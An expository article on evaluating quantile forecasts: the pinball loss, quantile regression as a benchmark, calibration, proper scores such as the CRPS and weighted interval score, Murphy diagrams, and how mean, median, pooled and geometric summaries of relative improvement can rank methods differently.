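# Scoring quantile forecasts and comparing forecasting algorithms with a quantile regression benchmark

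## Quantile forecasts, the pinball loss and quantile regression

A quantile forecast is a number that a future quantity should stay at or below with a stated probability. Hydrologists, electricity planners, retailers, epidemiologists and banks issue such forecasts when a single best guess doesn't give enough information. Researchers who propose a new forecasting algorithm usually score its quantile forecasts with a penalty called the pinball loss. They then report how much lower the penalty is than that of a simple reference method, often linear quantile regression, over many series of observations. The result can depend on how they summarize the scores, because the best method can differ between the mean, the median and the average rank.

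Suppose an engineer wants to forecast tomorrow's average flow into one district of a city's water network. The best guess might be 9 litres per second. A forecast of 12 litres per second at level 0.9 means a predicted 90% chance that the flow will be 12 or lower. The quantile level is that probability, written as a number between 0 and 1. Level 0.5 gives the median, and forecasts at levels 0.1 and 0.9 bound an 80% prediction interval.

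The district's pump operator has more use for the 0.9 quantile, 12, than for the best guess, 9. Filling the tank overnight to the best guess will leave it short on about half of all days, while filling it to the 0.9 quantile reduces that to about one day in ten. A stock manager ordering fresh food faces the same choice. A bank must also prepare for bad days, so it forecasts the 1% quantile of tomorrow's return, known in the industry as Value-at-Risk.

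### The pinball loss

If tomorrow's flow turns out to be 10, the forecast of 12 was not wrong, since the engineer expected the flow to end below 12 nine times in ten. The plain distance between forecast and outcome therefore makes a poor score. The pinball loss keeps the distance but weights it according to the side on which the outcome falls. For a forecast q at level τ and an outcome y:

- if y is above q, the loss is τ × (y − q);
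- if y is at or below q, the loss is (1 − τ) × (q − y).

With q = 12 and τ = 0.9, an outcome of 10 gives a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and an outcome of 15 gives a loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Each litre of flow above the forecast adds nine times as much loss as each litre below it. The weights swap at level 0.1 and are equal at level 0.5, where the loss is half the absolute error.

The weights make the average loss lowest when exactly one day in ten ends above the forecast. Raising the forecast from 12 to 13 adds 0.1 to the loss on every day that ends below 12 and subtracts 0.9 on every day that ends above 13. Raising it therefore lowers the average loss as long as more than one day in ten ends above the forecast. This can't be seen from a single day, so forecasters always average the loss over many days.

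For some users, the pinball loss equals the money they lose. If a shop forgoes 90 cents of profit on each loaf it runs short and loses 10 cents on each loaf it throws away, its total loss in dollars is the pinball loss at level 0.9, with the number of loaves stocked as the forecast. If both mistakes cost the same, the shop should stock the median of its forecast demand.

*Probabilistic water demand forecasting using quantile regression algorithms* (Papacharalampous and Langousis, 2021) uses the formula above, but some authors double the loss. The documentation of *quantile_score*, a function in the R package scoringutils, does this, which gives losses of 0.4 and 5.4 for the two days in the example. Doubling makes the loss at level 0.5 equal to the absolute error. It also makes the average over many evenly spaced levels approximate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a penalty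 for a whole predictive distribution. Doubling doesn't change rankings or percentage improvements, but readers comparing raw scores from two papers have to check which convention each paper follows.

### Linear quantile regression

Linear quantile regression forecasts a quantile as a weighted sum of predictors. For the gauge, the predictors might be yesterday's flow and temperature, and the forecast at level 0.9 is an intercept, plus one weight times the flow, plus another times the temperature. The method picks the intercept and weights that minimise the average pinball loss on past data. Ordinary linear regression has the same form but minimises the squared errors, so it forecasts the mean. Each quantile level needs its own fit, with its own intercept and weights.

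Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in *Regression Quantiles* (1978), extending median regression to levels other than 0.5. The median version is much older. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces it to Boscovich in the 18th century and to Edgeworth, who proposed in 1888 to choose both the slope and the intercept of a line by minimising the sum of absolute errors. Edgeworth's proposal made little progress until the 1950s, when researchers saw that the task is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. Each miss can be split into an amount above the line, weighted by τ, and an amount below it, weighted by 1 − τ. The weighted total is linear in these amounts, so a standard solver can find its minimum.

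If the model has an intercept, the share of past outcomes below the fitted line is close to the chosen level τ. Koenker shows that if no more than p outcomes lie exactly on the fit, τ is between N/n and (N + p)/n, where n is the number of past outcomes, N is the number strictly below the fit, and p is the number of fitted coefficients, including the intercept. With 1,000 past days, two predictors and a level of 0.9, between 897 and 900 days fall below the line. With 52 predictors, the number that Papacharalampous and Langousis used, the range widens to between 847 and 900.

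Because each level is fitted separately, the fits can contradict each other. Suppose the median fit for the gauge is 2 + 0.8 × yesterday's flow, and the fit at level 0.9 is 5 + 0.6 × yesterday's flow. The two lines meet at a flow of 15. After a day at 20, the median forecast is 18 and the 0.9 forecast is 17, which is impossible for any distribution. Forecasters call this quantile crossing. Koenker points out that in a model that predicts a series from its own past values, crossing must happen somewhere in the range of the data whenever the slope changes with the level, so the straight lines are at best a local approximation. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes two common remedies, which are to forbid crossing during the fit or to repair the forecasts afterwards, for example by sorting them.

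### Why it serves as a benchmark

Papacharalampous and Langousis compared seven methods of forecasting daily water demand and used the simplest, linear quantile regression, as the benchmark. The other methods had settings that someone had to choose, such as 2,000 boosting iterations for one, 2,000 trees for another, and one hidden node for a small neural network. Linear quantile regression needed no such choices and runs quickly. Two teams that fit it to the same data with the same predictors should also get the same forecasts, which is much of what a benchmark needs.

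Quantile regression also needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. By contrast, a common shortcut in finance is to forecast the variance of tomorrow's return and read the quantiles off a normal curve, which gives the wrong quantiles if the errors are lopsided or have heavy tails. Koenker and Bassett reported that estimators built on their method were about as efficient as least squares when the errors are normal, and much better under a wide range of other error shapes. Their result concerns estimating the coefficients of a linear model, so it supports the method's robustness but is little evidence of how it will rank as a forecaster. Papacharalampous and Tyralis (2022), in *A review of machine learning concepts and methods for addressing challenges*, recommend quantile regression algorithms in general where the right distribution is unknown, where the data contain many outliers,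 or where the spread of the outcomes changes with the predictors.

For comparing scores, the most important reason to use quantile regression as the benchmark is that it is trained on the pinball loss, which researchers later use to judge it. A method that minimises squared error may score worse on pinball loss only because it was trained on a different loss. Three of the rivals in the water demand study (linear boosting, gradient boosting machines and quantile regression neural networks) also minimise the pinball loss, so when one of them beats the benchmark, the gain should come from how it builds its forecasts and limits overfitting. Generalised random forests, a fourth rival, use a different training criterion, so the source of any gain is less clear.

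The benchmark is weak in the far tail. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2022), in *Hydrological post-processing for predicting extreme quantiles*, fitted it to two years of daily flow in each of 180 US river basins and tested it on the following two years. Daily flow should exceed its 0.9999 quantile about once in 27 years. The benchmark severely underestimated this quantile compared with a method that extrapolates from extreme value theory. In the basin they plot, its forecasts at 0.9999 were almost the same as those at 0.9990. At level 0.97 the two methods were equivalent. Two years of data usually contain no once-in-27-years flow, so beating linear quantile regression at such an extreme level is a much smaller achievement than beating it at 0.9.

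### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if outcomes fall below each quantile, or inside each interval, as often as stated. Outcomes should fall below a 0.9 quantile nine times in ten and inside an 80% interval eight times in ten. Coverage is the observed share, found by counting. Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals, and depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

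Coverage is easy to explain, but it is not enough to rank methods, because useless forecasts can have perfect coverage. If the flow at the gauge is 10 every day and the forecast is 1,000 on nine days and 0 on the tenth, exactly 90% of the outcomes fall below the forecast, which is perfect coverage at level 0.9. The pinball loss penalizes these forecasts heavily, averaging 90 per day, compared with 0.2 for a constant forecast of 12.

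A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows that honest forecasters can produce the same problem. At each of 10,000 steps, a computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster saw μ and issued the true distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster mixed the true distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, picked at random among three wrong distributions, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

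| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters' intervals have coverage within a percentage point of the nominal 90%, and the unfocused forecaster is about as close to it as the ideal one. The intervals differ more in width. The climatological interval is 41% wider than the ideal one, so a pump operator who relied on it would hold much more water in reserve for the same protection. The CRPS ranks the four forecasters in the same order as interval width.

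On real data, the forecasts with the lowest pinball loss can fail a calibration test that the forecasts with the highest loss pass. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, scored one-day-ahead forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on the S&P E-mini, a heavily traded stock index future, from 2008 to the start of 2022. A model that used price movements within each day had the lowest average pinball loss, 4.018. The crudest method, which took the 1% quantile of the previous 250 trading days, had the highest, 5.114. But the crudest method was the only one of three to pass a calibration test, which regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and looks for systematic error, and the model with the lowest loss failed it decisively.

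Dimitriadis and Puke explain the reversal by splitting each average score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination (how well the forecasts tell risky days from quiet ones) and a term that is the same for every method. The crude method's miscalibration penalty was 0.19 smaller, but its discrimination credit was 1.29 smaller, because a quantile taken from 250 past days reacts slowly when a crisis begins. They add that banking rules rely heavily on calibration tests, and could therefore label the best forecasts invalid and accept the worst.

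Researchers rank methods by the pinball loss because it penalizes both missed outcomes and needlessly wide intervals in a single number. They then use coverage to help explain the scores.

### From one gauge to many

A method's score on its training data is weak evidence of how well it will forecast. If a column of random numbers is added to the predictors of a linear quantile regression, the training loss cannot rise, because the fit can give the new column a weight of zero. In practice the loss falls a little, because some of the noise matches the outcomes by chance. Coverage on the training data is also weak evidence, because Koenker's bound keeps it near the stated level however poor the predictors are. Researchers therefore fit the methods on one part of each record and score the forecasts on a test part not used for fitting. For time series, the test part comes later, as it would in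 real use.

The water demand study shows the usual layout. Papacharalampous and Langousis collected daily flows from 54 gauges in the Greek city of Patras, recorded between 2015 and 2020. They predicted each gauge's daily flow from its flows on the previous seven days and from 15 weather variables on each of the previous three days, 52 predictors in all. They trained all the methods on the first half of each gauge's record and tested them on the second half, at levels 0.025, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.975. They then averaged the pinball loss over the test days for every combination of gauge, method and level. With 54 gauges, seven methods and five levels, this gave 1,890 average scores.

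Each of those scores depends on few informative days. A four-year record leaves about 730 days for testing, and the outcome should exceed a calibrated forecast at level 0.975 on only about 18 of them.

The scores are also in litres per second, like the flows. The average flow was 0.06 litres per second at the smallest gauge and 95.65 at the largest, so a 10% error adds about 1,600 times as much to the score at the largest gauge as at the smallest. A plain average of the scores would mostly reflect a few big districts, so Papacharalampous and Langousis, like most researchers in the field, reported relative improvements over the benchmark, along with each method's rank at each gauge.

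## What mathematical proofs establish about the pinball loss and the CRPS

Relative improvements and ranks are both computed from average pinball losses, so they are informative only if better forecasts have lower expected losses. A short proof shows that no forecast has a lower expected pinball loss than the true quantile, but the proofs guarantee much less about how two wrong forecasts compare.

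### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

The argument is the earlier step from a forecast of 12 to one of 13, made very small. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at or below q, and raise the forecast q by a tiny amount d. If the outcome is below the forecast, which has probability F(q), the loss rises by (1 − τ) × d. If the outcome is above it, which has probability 1 − F(q), the loss falls by τ × d. The expected loss therefore changes by

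(1 − τ) × d × F(q) − τ × d × (1 − F(q)) = d × (F(q) − τ).

The slope of the expected pinball loss is F(q) − τ. It is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when F(q) is above τ, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the quantile at level τ. The proof assumes only that the distribution has a finite mean, without which the expected loss may not exist. If F is flat at height τ, every point on the flat stretch is a valid quantile and has the same expected loss.

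The slope also gives the increase in expected loss from a wrong forecast, which is the area between F and a horizontal line at height τ, from the true quantile to the forecast. This area is small close to the true quantile. If the outcome is standard normal, the true 0.9 quantile is 1.28 and its expected loss is 0.175. A forecast of 1.0 has an expected loss of 0.183, only 4% more, although outcomes exceed it 16% of the time instead of 10%. Reducing the expected loss by a few percent can therefore change coverage visibly.

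### Consistent and proper scores

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a score consistent for a quantile if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true quantile, whatever the distribution of the outcome. The score is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher expected score. The pinball loss at level 0.9 is consistent for the 0.9 quantile but not for the mean or the 0.95 quantile, so the score has to match the quantity the forecaster was asked to predict.

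A simulation by Gneiting shows what can happen when a score is not consistent for the quantity being forecast. Three forecasters each predicted a volatile daily asset value 100,000 times. A "statistician" knew the process and reported the true mean for the next day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and had about one eighteenth of the statistician's absolute percentage error. The optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast. The statistician lost because none of these scores is consistent for the mean. When Gneiting added a forecaster who reported the best answer for each score, such as the median for absolute error, that forecaster won on every score.

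Proper scoring rules are the counterpart of consistent scores for forecasters who issue a whole distribution. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution can't lower the expected penalty by reporting a different one, and strictly proper if every other report raises it. Gneiting proves that applying a consistent score to a quantile of the reported distribution always gives a proper rule, though usually not a strictly proper one. For example, two distributions with the same 0.9 quantile get the same pinball loss at level 0.9, however much they differ elsewhere. A ranking at one level is therefore evidence about that level only.

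Tuning a forecast to an improper scoring rule can make it far too confident. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) evaluates 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead from five runs of a weather model. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the average of the five runs, with a spread equal to the spread of the runs times an inflation factor. The typical error was about 1.55 times the spread of the runs, so the factor should have been well above 1. Four proper rules gave their best scores at factors between 1.62 (the CRPS) and 2.41 (the logarithmic score, which is the log of the density that the forecast gives to the outcome). Two improper rules, one based only on the density at the outcome and the other only on the probability within one millibar of it, gave their best scores at 0.05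 and 0.02. A forecaster tuning to either would have claimed almost no uncertainty, and meteorologists had used one of them to assess weather forecasts.

### The CRPS

The CRPS compares the whole forecast distribution F with the outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the threshold x is at or above the outcome y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, the CRPS squares the difference between this term and the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below x, then integrates the squares over all thresholds. It has the same unit as the data and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Gneiting and Raftery state that it is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean.

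The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 × ∫ (pinball loss at level τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

Fakoor and colleagues credit this identity to a hydrology paper, *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables* (Laio and Tamea, 2007), and give a more careful proof. A quick version starts by dividing the pinball loss into slices. With a forecast of 12 litres at level 0.9 and an outcome of 15 litres, the loss is 2.7, or 0.9 for each litre between 12 and 15. In general, each threshold x between the forecast and the outcome contributes τ if the outcome is above x and the forecast is not, and 1 − τ if the forecast is above x and the outcome is not.

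For a fixed threshold x, the charges integrated over all levels equal half the squared difference in the first formula. If the outcome is above x, the charges come from the quantiles at or below x, whose levels run from 0 to F(x), and integrating τ over that range gives ½ × F(x)². If the outcome is at or below x, the charges come from the levels between F(x) and 1, and integrating 1 − τ gives ½ × (1 − F(x))². Integrating these totals over all thresholds and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

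A correct standard normal forecast provides a check. Its expected pinball loss at each level equals the height of the normal density at that quantile, which is 0.399 at the median, 0.175 at level 0.9 and 0.027 at level 0.99. Twice the integral of these heights over all levels is 1/√π, or 0.564. The threshold formula gives the same number, which matches the ideal forecaster's average CRPS of 0.56 in the simulation described earlier.

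### The interval score and the weighted interval score

Many forecasters issue intervals rather than distributions. The two ends of a central interval are quantiles, so two pinball losses can score it. Write 1 − α for the stated coverage, l for the lower end and u for the upper end. If the outcome is inside the interval, the losses at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2 add up to (α/2) × (u − l). If it is outside, the sum grows by exactly the distance to the nearer end. Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score:

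interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval).

For an 80% interval from 6 to 12 litres per second, α is 0.2. An outcome of 10 scores 6, the width of the interval. An outcome of 15 scores 6 + 10 × 3 = 36.

The interval score also penalizes a flaw that can't be seen from overall coverage and average width, even when both are reported. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 steps of a series whose predictability changes from step to step, and compared two kinds of 95% interval. One used the true quantiles at each step, and the other had the smallest average width that still gave 95% coverage overall, shrinking to a single point when the series was least predictable. Both covered 95% of outcomes. The second kind was 5% shorter on average (3.79 against 4.00) but had a worse interval score, 10.64 against 9.55.

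Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, combine several intervals and the median into the weighted interval score, or WIS. With K intervals and predictive median m,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × (interval score of the interval with that α)] / (K + ½).

The weights α/2 undo the factor 2/α, so the WIS is simply the average of the doubled pinball losses over the 2K + 1 quantile levels involved. It is proper, and with many evenly spaced levels it approaches the CRPS. With few or uneven levels the match is looser, as the same correct standard normal forecast shows:

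| Levels scored | Expected average of doubled pinball losses |
|---|---|
| All levels (the CRPS) | 0.564 |
| 99 levels: 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99 | 0.570 |
| 9 levels: 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | 0.617 |
| 23 levels: 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 | 0.503 |

The 23 levels are those of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, for which Bracher and colleagues wrote their guide. Expected losses are small at extreme levels, so leaving those levels out raises the average and adding more of them lowers it. Raw scores from different sets of levels are therefore not comparable, even if papers call them all a WIS or an approximate CRPS.

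Scoring a forecast at 9 levels also does not test it beyond the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Suppose a forecaster reports the correct standard normal distribution up to level 0.9 but rules out any outcome above 1.28. One outcome in ten will exceed 1.28, yet the forecast gets the same score on the 9 levels as the true distribution. A finer grid hardly helps, because even the full CRPS rises only from 0.564 to 0.567, less than half a percent. The increase is small because the CRPS integrates squared differences in probability, and the square of a small probability is very small.

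The same leniency toward thin tails appears in scores of real forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compared scores for 26 models from the 2016/2017 season of a US flu forecasting challenge. The WIS on 23 quantile levels agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS. Two models did comparatively well on both but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, because their central forecasts were fairly accurate but their tails were too thin. For forecasts of floods or hospital surges, it helps to look at the losses at the high levels separately, since an average over all levels will mostly reflect the middle of the distribution.

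### Means keep the target, medians move it

If the true quantile has the lowest expected loss on each day, it also has the lowest expected total over all days. Gneiting proves more generally that any sum or weighted mean of consistent scores is consistent if the weights are not negative. Researchers can therefore average pinball losses over days, levels and series without giving forecasters a reason to misreport.

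However, the weights must not depend on the outcomes being scored. Gneiting shows that multiplying a consistent score by a weight w(y) changes the target to the quantile of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to w(y) times the true density. For example, suppose a stream has many low days and a few floods, with a median flow of 10 and a log flow that is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Its true 0.9 quantile is 36. Dividing each day's pinball loss by that day's flow, to approximate a percentage error, lowers the best forecast to 13, which the flow exceeds 39% of the time.

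Dividing by a benchmark's average loss on the same outcomes raises a milder version of this problem. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They also cite Allan Murphy's 1973 result that, for the skill score meteorologists use with yes-or-no events, the gain from misreporting vanishes as the number of independent forecasts grows. They suggest that the same may hold for other skill scores. On a single series, the division can't change the order of the methods, because all their losses are divided by the same number.

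Taking the median of the losses is a larger departure. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and the level is 0.9. For a forecast q, the loss is at most m if the outcome lies between q − 10m and q + 1.11m, a range of length 11.1m. The median loss is the m at which this range holds half of all outcomes. It is smallest when the range is the shortest interval that holds half of all outcomes, which runs from −0.67 to 0.67. That gives m = 0.121 and q = 0.54.

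At level 0.9, the forecast with the lowest median loss is 0.54, which outcomes exceed 29% of the time instead of 10%. The true quantile, 1.28, has a higher median loss (0.147) but a lower mean loss, 0.175 compared with 0.240 for 0.54. The gap between the two forecasts is wider at level 0.99, where the true quantile is 2.33 and the median loss is lowest at 0.66. The median ignores the size of the largest losses, which for a high quantile occur on days when the outcome exceeds the forecast.

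Researchers seldom take a median over days. More often they average the losses within each series and then take the median over series. This is much safer with long test sets, because each average is close to the expected loss. The true quantiles minimise the expected loss for every series, so they also minimise the median of those expected losses. With only a few outcomes per series, the forecast that minimises the median can again differ from the true quantiles.

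### Ranking two wrong forecasts

Propriety and consistency guarantee that the true forecast minimizes the expected score, but in practice every forecast is wrong to some degree. If two constant forecasts lie on the same side of the true quantile, the closer one has the lower expected pinball loss, because the slope of the expected loss, F(q) − τ, is negative below the quantile and positive above it. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves that this ordering holds for every consistent score. If one forecast is too low and the other too high, the order can depend on the score.

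There are many consistent scores to choose from. Gneiting reviews the proof that, under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the quantile at level τ exactly when it has the form

(1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (g(q) − g(y)),

where g is any function that never decreases. Setting g(x) = x gives the pinball loss. Setting g(x) = log x gives the pinball loss on the logarithms of forecast and outcome, which has the same target.

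The two scores disagree on the stream whose 0.9 quantile is 36. If one forecaster always says 25 and another always says 52, 25 has the lower pinball loss on the original values (5.15 against 5.23), but 52 has the lower loss on their logarithms (0.186 against 0.189). These are expected values, so more data would not remove the disagreement. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) credits Andrew Patton with the general point that two imperfect forecasts can swap ranks when the score changes, even with unlimited data.

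Proper scores for whole distributions have the same limit. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one with mean 60 and a wide spread, the other with mean 80 and a narrower spread. If the count is 190, the forecast with mean 60 gets the better logarithmic score, because its wider tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast with mean 80 gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9), because its quantiles are closer to 190. Both scores are valid, but a hospital planner would probably prefer the WIS.

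### Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues explain why consistent scores rank forecasts differently, and give a way to check whether the difference matters. They prove that every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold. These are the scores used above to link the pinball loss with the CRPS. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally, and the pinball loss on logarithms gives the threshold x a weight of 1/x, so low thresholds count for more.

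Each elementary score corresponds to a yes-or-no decision. For example, a pump operator can hire a water tanker that is useful only if tomorrow's flow exceeds 14. Hiring it needlessly costs 10 dollars, and lacking it when the flow exceeds 14 costs 90. The best rule is to hire the tanker whenever the 0.9 quantile is above 14. If the operator applies this rule to a forecast, the average elementary score at threshold 14 is the operator's average regret, in hundreds of dollars, compared with someone who knew the flow in advance. An operator with a bigger tank has a different threshold and may prefer a different forecaster.

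A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold. Ehm and colleagues named it after Murphy, who drew similar plots for weather forecasts in 1977. The area under a curve is the forecaster's average pinball loss. If one curve is nowhere above another, its forecaster does at least as well on every consistent score, and for every operator of this kind. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights given to the thresholds. For the stream, the curves for the forecasts of 25 and 52 cross at 36. The forecast of 25 does worse at thresholds below 36, which the logarithms emphasise, and the forecast of 52 does worse above. To check whether one curve is nowhere above another with real data, it is enough to compare them at every forecast and outcome in the test set.

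On real forecasts, the Murphy diagram sometimes gives a clear answer. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting the 0.9 quantile of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind energy centre in the Pacific Northwest, over 5,136 hours in 2003. The first was a simple autoregressive benchmark, which predicts wind speed from its own recent values, and the second allowed for changing wind regimes and used measurements from other sites. Both were close to calibrated, with 90.9% of outcomes below the benchmark's forecasts and 89.7% below the second method's. The second method's forecasts were lower on average, 9.2 metres per second against 9.7, and it also did better in the Murphy diagram, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing the pinball loss.

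Other curves cross, as in a version of the simulation described earlier in which Ehm and colleagues doubled the unfocused forecaster's errors. At level 0.9 the curves of the unfocused and the climatological forecaster intersect, so neither is better on every consistent score. The curves also crossed for surveys of professional forecasters and of consumers that forecast mean US inflation over 129 quarters. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, possibly because the consumers' forecasts were closer to the high inflation of the years up to 1992. The confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so this crossing could be due to chance.

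### Scores grow with the scale of the series

If all flows and forecasts double, the pinball loss and the CRPS double as well. A change of units therefore doesn't change the ranking of forecasts on one series, but scale matters when scores are averaged over several series, as with the gauges in Patras. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give an example with two normal outcomes whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, where the same relative error adds ten times as much loss on the more variable outcome.

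Suppose model A gets the distribution of the variable outcome exactly right but doubles the standard deviation of the steady one. Model B gets the steady outcome's distribution exactly right but overstates the standard deviation of the variable one by 50%. Model A's error raises the expected CRPS of the steady outcome by 16%, while model B's error raises that of the variable outcome by only 5%. Model A still has the lower, and so better, average CRPS over the two outcomes, at 0.315 against 0.324.

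The same thing happens within a single series if its predictability changes over time. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 steps with changing volatility, and counted how often each score ranked the true model above one with the wrong spread. The CRPS did so considerably less often than the logarithmic score. To fix this, they propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the forecast's error by the forecast's own spread and adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of that spread. Without the penalty, a forecaster could improve the score by reporting a huge spread. Bolin and Wallin prove that the scaled version is strictly proper, and that it penalizes a small mistake of a given relative size equally at every scale. In their simulation it did about as well as the logarithmic score. It also ranks model B first in the example above.

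Users sometimes want larger series to count for more. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease cases by county, removing the scale would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. Bracher and colleagues likewise argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalised more heavily than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. For sales of different products or flows in different districts, there is often no such reason to give larger series more weight, and competition organisers commonly divide each series' losses by a measure of its past variability.

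## How relative improvement over a benchmark is calculated across many series

Instead of dividing by a series' past variability, researchers can divide by a benchmark's loss on the same test days. For a single series, this gives the relative improvement:

relative improvement = 1 − (method's average loss ÷ benchmark's average loss).

If linear quantile regression has an average pinball loss of 0.40 litres per second at a gauge and a neural network has 0.36, the network's relative improvement is 10%. Zero means the two did equally well, and a negative value means the benchmark did better. The units cancel because multiplying the forecasts and observations by a positive constant multiplies the pinball loss by the same constant. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) calls this property homogeneity of order 1.

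Meteorologists call this quantity a skill score. They adopted it, according to Gneiting and Raftery, because weather is harder to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so raw scores from different places are hard to compare. A percentage is also easier to act on than a raw loss. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, suggest that a 10% improvement over a simple benchmark might persuade a user to adopt a new method, while 1% might not be worth the effort.

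The general formula for a skill score divides the gain over the benchmark by the gain that a perfect forecast would make. A perfect forecast has a pinball loss and a CRPS of zero, so for these scores it reduces to the formula above. The general formula is useless for the logarithmic score of a predictive density because, as Wheatcroft (2019) notes in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, the perfect value of that score is infinite.

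### Four summaries and one table

A study of many series has one relative improvement per series and usually has to report a single number. Write r for a method's loss on a series divided by the benchmark's loss on the same series. Four summaries are common:

- the mean relative improvement, which is the average of 1 − r over the series;
- the median relative improvement, which is the middle value of 1 − r;
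- the pooled relative improvement, which is 1 minus the method's total loss over all series divided by the benchmark's total loss;
- the geometric relative improvement, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios r. With n series, the geometric mean is the nth root of their product.

Suppose a water utility has five gauges. Method A's loss is 10% lower than the benchmark's at the four largest gauges but twice the benchmark's at the smallest, while method B's loss is 2% lower at all five.

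| Gauge | Benchmark's loss | Method A's loss | Method B's loss | A's improvement | B's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9.8 | +10% | +2% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.92 | +10% | +2% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.96 | +10% | +2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | +10% | +2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.49 | −100% | +2% |

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −12% | +2% | B |
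| Median | +10% | +2% | A |
| Pooled | +6.9% | +2% | A |
| Geometric | −5.6% | +2% | B |

Method A also has the better average rank, 1.2 against 1.8, because it beats B at four of the five gauges. The arithmetic is correct, and if these were the expected losses, more test days would not settle which method is better.

The mean of the relative improvements gives every gauge the same weight, regardless of size. It suits a regulator who holds all districts to the same standard and regards a 100% rise in a village's loss as ten times as bad as a 10% rise in a city's. Its main weakness is that an improvement can't exceed 100% but a deterioration has no limit. A method that halves the loss at one gauge and doubles it at another scores +50% and −100%, for a mean of −25%.

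The median suits an engineer who is about to install one new gauge and wants to know what improvement to expect at a typical site. It would stay at +10% even if A's loss at gauge 5 were 1,000. This insensitivity does little harm if the engineer can spot a failing method and go back to the benchmark, but it is dangerous if the failure would go unnoticed.

The pooled figure suits the utility's finance director, who pays for the misses at all five gauges and wants to know how much the total would fall. It is a mean of the five improvements, weighted by the benchmark's losses, so gauge 1 has 57% of the weight and gauge 5 has less than 3%. If A had doubled the loss at gauge 1 and cut it by 10% at the other four, the pooled figure would be −53%, but the other three summaries would not change.

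Pooling also needs a common unit, and an error of one unit should matter about equally on every series. Recording gauge 5 in centilitres per second and the others in litres per second would raise gauge 5's losses to 50 for the benchmark and 100 for A, and change A's pooled improvement from +6.9% to −72%. Pohle and colleagues sum scores before dividing when they combine forecasts of US economic growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. All three are percentages, so their scores share a unit, but the variable with the largest losses still counts most.

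In the geometric figure, halving the loss on one series cancels out doubling it on another. This suits comparisons across unrelated series, such as river flows, electricity prices and shop sales, whose losses have no meaningful total. However, the figure can improve while the total loss grows sharply. A method that cuts a loss of 0.5 to 0.05 on one series and raises a loss of 10 to 50 on another has a geometric improvement of 29%, although its total loss is almost five times the benchmark's. A zero loss on one series also makes the geometric mean of the ratios zero, whatever happens on the other series. This can happen when a product doesn't sell during the test period and a method forecasts zero throughout.

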